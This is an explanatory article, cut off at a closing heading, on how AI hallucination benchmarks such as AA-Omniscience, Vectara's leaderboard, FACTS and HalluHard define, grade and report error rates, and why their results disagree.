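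Among the models with the lowest rates was LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. Its name indicates that it has 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. That is tiny by current standards. A rate of 8% means that it gives false answers to at most 8% of all questions, fewer than Fable 5.2. But Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models generally recall fewer facts. If LFM3-1.7B answered 5% of the questions correctly, it would still give more wrong answers than right ones, and it would give no answer to almost nine in ten questions. An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's August leaderboard, at 1%.

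### The case for and against the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate is still useful despite these examples. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to produce the right one, which accuracy doesn't show. A model is likely to lack the right answer when a lawyer asks about an obscure provision, and declining keeps the lawyer from relying on an invented rule. Fable 5.2 recalls far more than the models of 2025, but the published figures suggest that it still gives a wrong answer more often than not when it lacks the right one, a tendency that isn't clear from its accuracy or net score.

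Failing to answer a question correctly is a poor proxy for not knowing the answer, because a model has to decide whether to answer before anyone marks it. Suppose a model answers every question, is 90% sure of each answer, and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and most users would want it to answer. But because it never declines, every question it misses counts as a hallucination, and its hallucination rate is 100%.

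Faulty questions also make up a larger share of the questions a model misses as models improve. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. If the same were true of AA-Omniscience, and the grader marked a model's true answers to those questions wrong, they would account for about 5% of GPT-5's misses (3 of 61 per 100 questions) but 14% of Fable 5.2's (3 of 21). Part of a strong model's hallucination rate could then come from errors in the answer key.

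A model's score on the Intelligence Index can fall slightly when it answers one more question correctly and makes no new mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the index and one minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight. A model that gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 9, roughly as Fable 5.2 does, earns 7.90 points for the first component and 2.14 for the second, a total of 10.04. If it then correctly answers one of the 9 questions it used to decline, the first component rises to 8.00, but the hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%, so the second falls to 2.00 and the total to 10.00. Its net score would rise by one point, as it should.

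The net score or the plain share of wrong answers is therefore safer for comparing models, and the hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy. Writers who leave out the rate's denominator can report impossible figures. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* described the rate as a share of all answers and gave 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which would total more than 100%.

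### One model, several rates

Many models let users choose an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, and Artificial Analysis tests each setting separately. On its December leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. At high effort the rate was 11%, as Artificial Analysis had reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* in October. Voss's headline figure of 4.2% fits the medium setting, but the headline didn't specify a setting. A competitor could have quoted the high-effort rate, which is more than twice as high, for the same model.

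More reasoning might lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have abstained. It might also turn some abstentions into right answers, which would raise the rate too. The two rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Effort also doesn't affect every model this way. For Fable 5.2 at high, extra-high and maximum effort, the published accuracy and net scores imply rates of about 57%, 59% and 57%, and rounding could easily account for the differences.

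A single leaderboard entry can also include answers from more than one model. When safety filters flag a message to Anthropic's Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes answers instead. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The score fairly reflected what a customer would get, but some of the answers behind it came from Opus 4.8.

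A change of grader can change the hallucination rate even when the model and the questions stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the responses when the benchmark launched. Its retirement led Artificial Analysis to switch to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the first half of 2026, and in August the firm switched again, to GPT-5.6 Luna. Fable 5's results span the August switch. When the model launched in June, its net score was 40 and its hallucination rate was 55%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* for the hallucination rate. Its net score was 43 on the August leaderboard, and its hallucination rate was 63.6% by September.

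| Fable 5, share of all questions | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 61% | 65% |
| Wrong | about 21% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | about 17% | 13% |

The new grader is the most likely cause. It seems to have marked correct some answers that the old one marked partly correct or not attempted. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, but the rate rose by almost 9 points because the denominator shrank. Opus 5's rate rose similarly, from a reported 50% at launch to about 62% on the August leaderboard, if both figures are for the same effort setting.

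This is a series break that readers could miss because the version number did not change. Someone who compared Fable 5's 55% from June with Fable 5.1's 72.6% from September would have found a rise of almost 18 points, twice the like-for-like rise.

### The change to version 1.1

The next, more visible break came in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience v1.1. This revision lowered most models' scores by dropping easy questions. It has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original. The firm also removed the 600 questions it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong.

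The invented model from earlier, with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, shows how dropping easy questions affects each figure. Suppose the tester deletes 20 questions that the model gets right:

| | Before (100 questions) | After (80 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 60, 20, 20 | 40, 20, 20 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Net score | 40 | 25 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 20% | 25% |
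| Wrong, of attempted questions | 25% | 33% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong, of questions not answered correctly) | 50% | 50% |

Deleting questions that the model answered correctly makes every figure worse except the hallucination rate, because that rate's denominator excludes correct answers. This is an advantage, since a tester can retire easy questions without changing the rate, but it holds exactly only if the model answered all the deleted questions correctly. A weaker model would have missed some of them, and the new and corrected questions in v1.1 could move any model's rate in either direction.

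Artificial Analysis removed the 600 public questions because a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or not, and raise its score without making it more reliable in general. It has published a new sample for v1.1. Across 86 models at the October launch, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points, which shows that the sample is representative. Outsiders can also use this close match to catch contamination later, because a model trained on the public questions would score noticeably higher on them than on the private ones.

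SimpleQA, the earlier test of this kind, has no such protection because OpenAI published all of its questions in 2024. In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question revision meant to remove wrong reference answers and near-duplicates and to cover topics more evenly. OpenAI now mostly uses other tests, and SimpleQA was not among the roughly 40 evaluations that Artificial Analysis listed in December 2026. It is now mainly useful for comparing new models with those from 2024 and 2025, which often have SimpleQA scores but no AA-Omniscience scores.

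## Tests that supply a source: Vectara, FACTS Grounding and HalluHard

People often ask a chatbot to work from a text, such as summarising a report or answering a question about a contract. Source-based tests measure how well it does this, which recall tests can't do. A well-known example is the Hallucination Leaderboard, which Vectara has run since 2023. The 14.3% rate for DeepSeek's R1 in the Times article came from this leaderboard.

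### How Vectara calculates its rate

Vectara gives a model a set of articles and tells it to summarise each one using only the information in it. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then compares each summary with its article and scores the summary from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations, and the hallucination rate is their share of all summaries.

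Models sometimes refuse to summarise an article. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports the share of articles the model did summarise as a separate "answer rate". A model that declines 200 of 1,000 articles and hallucinates in 40 of its 800 summaries has a hallucination rate of 5% and an answer rate of 80%. If it declined the hardest articles, the 5% makes it look more reliable than it is, so Vectara's chart of the top 25 models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

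The rate counts summaries, so it doesn't show how many claims were unsupported, and longer summaries have more chances to include an unsupported claim. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a summary with 15 claims has a 14% chance. The rate also doesn't measure how good a summary is, so a model that copied an unimportant sentence from each article would do very well.

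### The new articles of November 2025

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 mostly short articles. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, put the median length at about 217 words. By 2025, many models had such low hallucination rates that the test hardly separated them. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 0.8% and Vectara's own Mockingbird-2-Echo at 0.9%, a difference of about one summary in a thousand.

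In November 2025, Vectara replaced the articles with 7,731 new ones from fields including law, medicine and finance. Some run to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words. Vectara classes 51% of the articles as highly complex, giving as an example a passage from a technical manual about how an electronic device starts up. It also reworded the models' instructions. The grader seems to have changed too, since Tamber and colleagues described the old leaderboard as using the free version of HHEM, and the new one uses the commercial version.

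Hallucination rates rose, as Vectara had intended. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher on complex articles and tended to rise with length.

The test had changed, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. A reporter who compared o3-mini-high's 0.8% in August with the new leader's 3.3% in November could have mistakenly written that hallucinations at the top of the leaderboard had quadrupled in three months. The new instructions let a summary run to 20% of the article's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries, with more claims to get wrong.

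### DeepSeek's R1 under four graders

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Vectara tested it on the old articles, along with V3, DeepSeek's model without the added reasoning. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported hallucination rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. People then cited these results as evidence that reasoning makes models hallucinate more.

Vectara also had pairs of language models grade the same summaries, and it repeated the comparison with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and the general-purpose GPT-4o.

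| Grader | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

R1 hallucinated more than V3 according to every grader, but its rate was 3.7 times V3's according to HHEM and only about 1.5 times V3's according to the language models. The 14.3% that the Times quoted is by far the highest of four estimates for the same summaries. Even the ranking of OpenAI's models depends on the grader, because o1's summaries had more hallucinations than GPT-4o's according to HHEM and fewer according to the other graders. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning models in general were less faithful to their sources.

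Vectara suggested that R1 produces many borderline summaries, which score just below HHEM's threshold. Its evidence was that R1 and V3 had nearly the same median score (0.91 and 0.93), while R1 had a lower mean (0.82 against 0.92) and a much wider spread. But R1 would have the same median, mean and spread if 86% of its summaries scored 0.91 and the other 14% scored 0.25, far below the threshold. V3's figures are also inconsistent. With a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.06, at most about 2.4% of its summaries could have scored below 0.5, but Vectara reported 3.9%. Someone would have to read R1's flagged summaries to find out whether they contained serious errors.

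### How good the detectors are

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the verdicts of HHEM and rival detectors with human judgments of 660 summaries, ten each of 66 articles from Vectara's leaderboard. It scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of sound summaries it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. The free version of HHEM scored 51%, and the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 58%.

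These results make the detectors look worse than they usually are, because Bao and colleagues chose articles on which detectors disagreed. The free version of HHEM was one of those detectors. Tamber and colleagues found that it scored between 64% and 77% on three other sets of summaries, which is better than chance but still means many mistakes.

People also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In the first round of checking, annotators sometimes agreed no more often than chance would predict, though they agreed much more after discussing their differences. Bao and colleagues therefore separated "unwanted" hallucinations from "questionable" ones and from "benign" ones, which add something true or sensible that isn't in the article. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. Counting all three kinds raised its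 rate to 84% and dropped it to joint seventh, because it often added benign details.

A detector's mistakes can move a hallucination rate in either direction. If *h* is the true rate, *s* the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector catches and *f* the share of sound summaries that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = *s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)

A measured rate of 0.8% means that the detector wrongly flagged at most about 0.8% of that model's sound summaries, but it doesn't limit how many hallucinations the detector could have missed. If the detector made no false alarms and caught one hallucination in five, the true rate would be 4%. The results for R1 suggest that *s* and *f* differ from model to model, which would also distort comparisons.

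Tamber and colleagues developed a stricter grader, FaithJudge. This language model is given other summaries of the same article, along with the errors people found in them, before it grades a new one. With o3-mini-high as the judge, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on the FaithBench summaries, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. It correctly flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones.

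On the FaithJudge leaderboard, o3-mini-high had a hallucination rate of 12.5%, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). That is about 16 times its 0.8% on Vectara's old leaderboard. FaithJudge probably catches hallucinations that HHEM misses, but the tasks differ too. The FaithJudge leaderboard uses the hard articles from FaithBench and also has models answer questions from documents and write overviews of structured data. False alarms may add to the rate as well. FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of sound responses on FaithBench, though false alarms must be rarer for some models or tasks, since Gemini-2.5-Flash scored only 6.3% on the leaderboard. Running HHEM and FaithJudge on the same responses would show how much of the gap comes from the grader.

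Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. High rates help to sell those products, and the old leaderboard also put Vectara's own model close to the top. The articles are private, so outsiders can't check the results. However, Vectara's staff co-wrote the FaithBench and FaithJudge papers, which describe HHEM's weaknesses. The leaderboard is more useful for comparing models whose rates differ widely than for estimating how often a given model hallucinates.

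### FACTS: four scores and an average

Google's FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, tests models both with and without a source. It has four parts:

- Grounding asks for long answers based on a supplied document.
- Parametric is a recall test. Its questions reflect what many people want to know, but they cover less common topics and are ones that five open models all got wrong.
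- Search asks questions that usually take several steps to look up, and gives every model the same search engine.
- Multimodal asks about images. An answer must include the essential facts and contradict nothing that is known about the image.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, reported the share of acceptable answers in each part, so higher scores are better.

| Model | Grounding | Memory | Search | Images | Average |
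|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro had a higher average than its predecessor because it did much better at memory and search. Its grounding score was about 5 points lower, which is more than the margins of error can explain. A headline calling Google's new model more factual would have been fair for memory and search but wrong for grounding.

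VentureBeat presented the results as a 70% "factuality ceiling" because no model's average reached 70%. But the average combines very different tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro scored well above 70% on two of them. Subtracting a score from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate, because a model also loses marks when it declines to answer. On the questions models had to answer from memory, Claude 4.5 Opus declined 14% and GPT-5 mini declined 68%.

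In the grounding part of FACTS, an answer passes only if the document supports every factual claim in it and the answer properly addresses the request. The second condition rules out useless answers that could pass Vectara's test because they are faithful to the document. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, the answer that it "faced challenges" may be faithful, but it fails FACTS.

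The grounding scores also have a series break, because an earlier version of the test used the same prompts with different judges. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which collects scores from the earlier version, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%. Under the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, so the share of failed answers roughly doubled. Differences between the preview and the final model might explain some of the increase, but the new judges are much stricter.

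Cheng and colleagues compared old and new judges with human ratings of 320 answers. Their results imply that, with the original instructions, the old judges caught between 15% and 29% of the answers that people had rated unsupported. The new ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, caught 49% and 68%. But the new judges also rejected 17% and 27% of the answers that people had rated sound, against 1% to 21% for the old ones. The final score is the average of the two new judges' scores. If they wrongly rejected answers at these rates for every model, a model that never strayed from the document would score only about 78%, and part of any apparent ceiling on this task would come from the judges' errors.

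Google wrote the tests, and its models took the top two places. Its models also serve as judges in every part for which Cheng and colleagues name a judge. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, runs the evaluation and keeps some of the questions private. There are some safeguards. An OpenAI model shares the judging in the grounding part, and adding judges from OpenAI and xAI did not change the ranking in the memory part. Google also kept some search questions because its own models had failed them, a choice that would lower its older models' scores.

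### HalluHard: answers with citations

In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), the model has to find its own sources, unlike in Vectara's test or FACTS Grounding. The test has 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A typical legal question is whether a court should admit a certain witness's testimony. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims in each answer.

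Fan and colleagues wanted a hard test because existing ones had become too easy. GPT-5 with web search had reached 95% accuracy on SimpleQA. For the first three subjects, their grader picks out five claims from each response, searches for each claim's cited source and reads its full text where possible. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. One model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers knowledge that changes over time. The paper exists, but it says the reference answers should not change, so the claim counted as hallucinated.

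The hallucination rate for these subjects is the share of claims that fail. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader instead looks for software packages or functions that don't exist. If it finds even one, the whole response counts as hallucinated.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
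| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

Without search, the models had to cite sources from memory, which few people would expect them to do reliably. A true claim with the wrong citation also fails, so the 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 on medical questions doesn't mean that 86% of its medical claims were false. The averages are also awkward to quote because they combine shares of claims in three subjects with a share of responses in the fourth.

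Search helped a lot with research and medicine, but it made Claude Opus 4.5 slightly worse at programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse at law. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%, but the cited source still failed to support 52% of its claims, down from 74%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of unsupported claims fell further, from 84% to 30%. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which are often PDF files that the models couldn't open. Claude's lower rate may therefore be partly because it cited sources that are easier to read, and a scholar might still find GPT-5.2's citations more useful as a starting point.

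Error rates also changed over the course of a conversation, which single-question tests can't measure. They rose from one turn to the next in the subjects that required citations, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming the rates fell, probably because users' requests became narrower.

The grader agreed with two human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a reference was correct and 88% of those about whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on about 93% of both kinds of decision. This check covered only about 120 claims, all from research questions, so it gives little idea of how accurate the grader is on law or medicine. The grader's errors are still small compared with a fall from 84% to 30%.

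### Whether reasoning makes models less faithful

Later results on these tests give some support to the claim, which Vectara's test of R1 helped to spread, that reasoning models are less reliable. On Vectara's new leaderboard, R1's hallucination rate was still above 10%, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 was not far above the leader's 3.3%. In FACTS Grounding, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 36% and 29%, below the 46% of GPT-4.1, which doesn't use extended reasoning. So the spring 2025 reports that OpenAI's new reasoning models were less reliable hold for at least one source-based task as well as for recall.

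Other results point the opposite way. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, scored 70% in FACTS Grounding. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, an updated R1 and o3-mini-high had hallucination rates of 9.8% and 12.5%, both lower than GPT-4o's 15.9%. On the old Vectara leaderboard, where R1 did badly, o3-mini-high had one of the lowest rates.

The models in all these comparisons differ in size, training and age as well as in reasoning. Fan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by testing some models with it switched on and off. Reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 72% to 65% for GPT-5 and from 59% to 54% for GPT-5.2. It made no meaningful difference for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rate was 76% without reasoning and 77% with it.

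More reasoning did not always help further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at all three effort settings. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. A test like Vectara's, which fails a whole summary for an unsupported claim, would penalise longer answers more heavily than a test that measures the share of claims that are wrong. R1's poor result is good evidence about R1, and perhaps about how DeepSeek trained it, but these tests don't show that reasoning in general makes models less faithful to their sources.

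## Why the tests disagree: definitions, task mix and sampling error

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, where only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. That month it ranked outside the top 25 on Vectara's new leaderboard. GPT-5 also had mixed results. It gave a wrong answer to 81% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not answer correctly, but the University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* ranked two versions of it first and second among 37 models. The Hong Kong test was in Chinese and covered both false statements about the world and departures from a supplied text.

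### Eight models on four tests

The table compares eight models that have results on at least two of AA-Omniscience, FACTS, Vectara's leaderboard and HalluHard. Higher is better for AA-Omniscience and FACTS, and lower is better for the other two. The HalluHard figures are for models without web search. The table is not exhaustive, and settings such as reasoning effort differ between tests.

| Model | AA-Omniscience net score (Nov 2025) | FACTS memory (Dec 2025) | FACTS grounding (Dec 2025) | Vectara hallucination rate (Nov 2025) | HalluHard hallucination rate (Feb 2026) |
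|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 76.4% | 69.0% | 13.6% | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 5 | 33.2% | 54.8% | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 to 5 | 43.2% | 50.0% | | |
| Grok 4 | about 0 | 58.6% | 54.7% | over 10% | |
| GPT-5 | −10 | 55.8% | 69.6% | over 10% | 65% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | | 30.6% | 62.1% | | 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | | 29.0% | 61.8% | over 10% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | | | | a little over 3.3% | 76–77% |

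DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked near the top of Vectara's leaderboard but had the highest hallucination rate in the table on HalluHard. GPT-5 matched Gemini 3 Pro at answering from a document but finished 23 points behind it on AA-Omniscience.

A rank correlation measures how far two tests put models in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and *n* is the number of models, then:

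rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Five models in the table have results on two recall tests, AA-Omniscience and the memory part of FACTS. If The Decoder lists the models in order of score, AA-Omniscience ranks them Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The memory part of FACTS ranks them Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.1 Opus. The Spearman rank correlation between the two orders is 0.1, or 0.3 if Grok 4 was in fact ahead of GPT-5.1 on AA-Omniscience.

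Five models are too few to show much about how closely the two tests agree. With so few, two unrelated tests would produce a correlation of 0.1 or more nearly half the time, and the usual approximation gives a 95% range of about −0.86 to 0.90 for a correlation of 0.1. The two tests might be almost unrelated, or their results might agree well for most models but not for these five.

FACTS provides a better sample, because Cheng and colleagues ran the same 15 models through all four of its parts. The correlation calculated from their scores is 0.28 between memory and grounding, with a range of roughly −0.3 to 0.7, and 0.04 between grounding and search. It runs from −0.10 to 0.54 across all six pairs of parts. OpenAI's o3 came fourth at memory and fourteenth at grounding, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came second at grounding and last at search. So even when one organisation tests the same models at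 the same time, a model's rank on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its rank on another. However, the 15 models were all fairly strong. Adding some weak ones would probably raise the correlations, since they would do badly at everything.

Tests sometimes agree better when they share a definition of hallucination. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* reports hallucination rates under 7% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 12% for GPT-4.1, and the two Gemini models are also far ahead on FACTS grounding. But Gemini 3 Pro came fourth on FACTS grounding and did poorly on Vectara's leaderboard, although both tests check answers against a document.

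### Definitions as choices

A true answer that contradicts a supplied document, like "Paris" in the Olympics example, is a hallucination under one definition but not another. Liu and colleagues propose that every definition of hallucination depends on a choice of reference facts and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. A test's designer also chooses how much of the reference the model can see. Once these choices are made, each claim in a response is true, false or unknown, and a response with at least one false claim contains a hallucination.

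In one example, a user writes that Freedonia is on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. A retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country in a 1933 Marx Brothers film. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. If the document overrides the user, the claim about the capital is false and the claim about the population is unknown. But if the user were writing a story, a designer could reasonably let the user's premise override the document, and the invented capital would no longer be an error.

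Applied to the four tests, the proposal shows how different their questions are:

| Test | Reference facts | What the model can see | Rule for conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, FACTS memory | An answer key | The question only | The key overrides the model's answer |
| Vectara, FACTS grounding | The supplied text | The whole text | The text overrides facts about the world |
| HalluHard | The source that the model cites | The conversation, and the web if search is on | The cited source overrides other evidence for the claim |

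A model could therefore know a fact, state it correctly and attach the wrong reference. It would pass on AA-Omniscience and fail on HalluHard.

The proposal doesn't settle which definition is best, so two testers could both follow it and publish very different rates. It is useful because it makes testers state their choices. But it doesn't fit some existing tests well. Vectara counts a claim as hallucinated if the article doesn't support it, while under the proposal a claim that nobody can check is unknown, not false. To reproduce Vectara's rate, a tester would have to treat the article as a complete account and count anything missing from it as false, including correct and harmless additions to a summary.

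Fan and colleagues object to source-based tests for a different reason. They argue that these tests are closely tied to instruction-following, because the model has to restrict itself to the supplied text when told to, and so may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate. This distinction matters to a researcher who wants to know why a model fails, but much less to someone who asked for a summary of a contract and got a clause that isn't in it.

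### Abstention, filters, graders and tools

Claude 4.1 Opus came second of the five models on AA-Omniscience and last on FACTS memory. The difference in scoring rules does not appear to explain this. AA-Omniscience, unlike FACTS, deducts points for wrong answers, which would favour a model that often declines. But Cheng and colleagues also published how often each model declined, so their FACTS results can be rescored with the AA-Omniscience formula, and the models stay in the same order. The net scores are about 54 for Gemini 3 Pro, 25 for Grok 4 and GPT-5, −2 for GPT-5.1 and −4 for Claude 4.1 Opus.

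The difference in questions is a more likely cause. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 39%, a gap of 3 points. On FACTS memory the gap was over 22 points. The AA-Omniscience questions draw on professional publications and software documentation, while the FACTS questions can be answered from Wikipedia and cover facts such as a boxer's record or a rapper's home town. Claude 4.1 Opus may be relatively stronger on professional and technical subjects.

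For other models, how abstentions are counted does change the order. On FACTS memory, o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%, so GPT-5 led by 64.3% to 58.2% among the questions each attempted. The effect is larger for GPT-5 mini, which answered 16.0% of all questions correctly, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.1, but was slightly ahead among attempted questions, at 49.6% to 48.7%.

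Removing easy questions raises error rates, as it did in AA-Omniscience v1.1. For example, if a model gets 5 of 100 questions wrong and the designer drops 90 that every model can answer, its error rate goes from 5% to 50%. A similar difference in question difficulty may explain much of the gap between LongFact and HalluHard, two tests that ask for long answers. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family can have a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, the older test, even without web browsing. GPT-5 averaged 65% on HalluHard. LongFact covers subjects that are well documented online, while half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers cited between 5 and 30 times. HalluHard also requires models to cite sources, so topic isn't the only difference.

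A filter can also favour particular models. For FACTS memory, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the answers using a search engine, and dropped questions for which it found no support in Wikipedia. People then checked every answer, but the remaining questions may still suit Gemini models slightly better than other models.

Changing the grader can affect results as much as changing the questions. Vectara's *Hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive* compares two versions of HHEM, its detection model, on summaries that people had already marked as hallucinated. Whatever the length of the source text, the commercial version caught at least 76% of them and the free version caught at most 38%. The median score for these summaries was at most 0.063 from the commercial version and at least 0.643 from the free one. Since the threshold is 0.5, the typical hallucinated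 summary fails under the commercial version and passes under the free one.

If neither version of Vectara's hallucination detector raised false alarms, a model that hallucinated in 10% of its summaries would have a measured rate of at least 7.6% with the commercial version and at most 3.8% with the free one. Vectara apparently switched from the free version to the commercial one in November 2025, which could have doubled the rates on its leaderboard even if the articles had stayed the same. Vectara has a commercial reason to overstate the paid version's performance, but even half the difference would invalidate a comparison between the old and new leaderboards.

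Scores and rankings both change when models can search the web. In FACTS, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 29.0% of the memory questions and 74.5% of the search questions correctly, and rose from eleventh place to fifth. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 63% on both and fell from second to thirteenth. The two parts use different questions, so the scores don't show how much search helped either model. But a ranking from a recall test may be of little use to someone whose chatbot searches the web.

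### How a change in task mix reverses a trend

A change in the proportions of easy and hard tasks can make a model appear to get worse while it gets better at everything. In this invented example, a model's error rate falls on both easy and hard questions, but the share of easy questions falls too:

| | Errors on easy questions | Errors on hard questions | Share of easy questions | Average error rate |
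|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 50% | 80% | 14% |
| After | 4% | 45% | 50% | 24.5% |

The average error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% in the first period and 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 45% = 24.5% in the second. A headline saying that errors had risen by three quarters would be arithmetically correct, but finding out whether the model improved requires holding the mix of questions constant. The average falls from 14% to 12.2% if 80% of the questions are easy in both periods, and from 27.5% to 24.5% if 50% are.

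The same arithmetic can make a model appear to improve when it has become worse. If error rates rose from 5% to 6% on easy questions and from 50% to 55% on hard ones, while the share of easy questions grew from 50% to 80%, the average error rate would fall from 27.5% to 15.8%. A company could truthfully announce that its model's error rate had dropped by over 40%, although the model had become worse at both kinds of task.

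A benchmark's task mix changes only when the tester revises the questions, as Artificial Analysis did when it removed easy ones from AA-Omniscience. In ordinary use, the mix can change all the time, because people who find that a chatbot handles simple requests well may start giving it harder ones. Correcting for this requires a record of each request's difficulty, which few published figures include.

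Task mix can also differ between two models on the same test. Accuracy on attempted questions covers only the questions a model chose to answer, and a cautious model probably skips the harder ones. GPT-5 mini attempted about a third of the FACTS memory questions and GPT-5.1 nearly nine in ten, so their almost identical accuracy on attempted questions comes from different sets of questions.

### The 2023 claim that GPT-4 was getting worse

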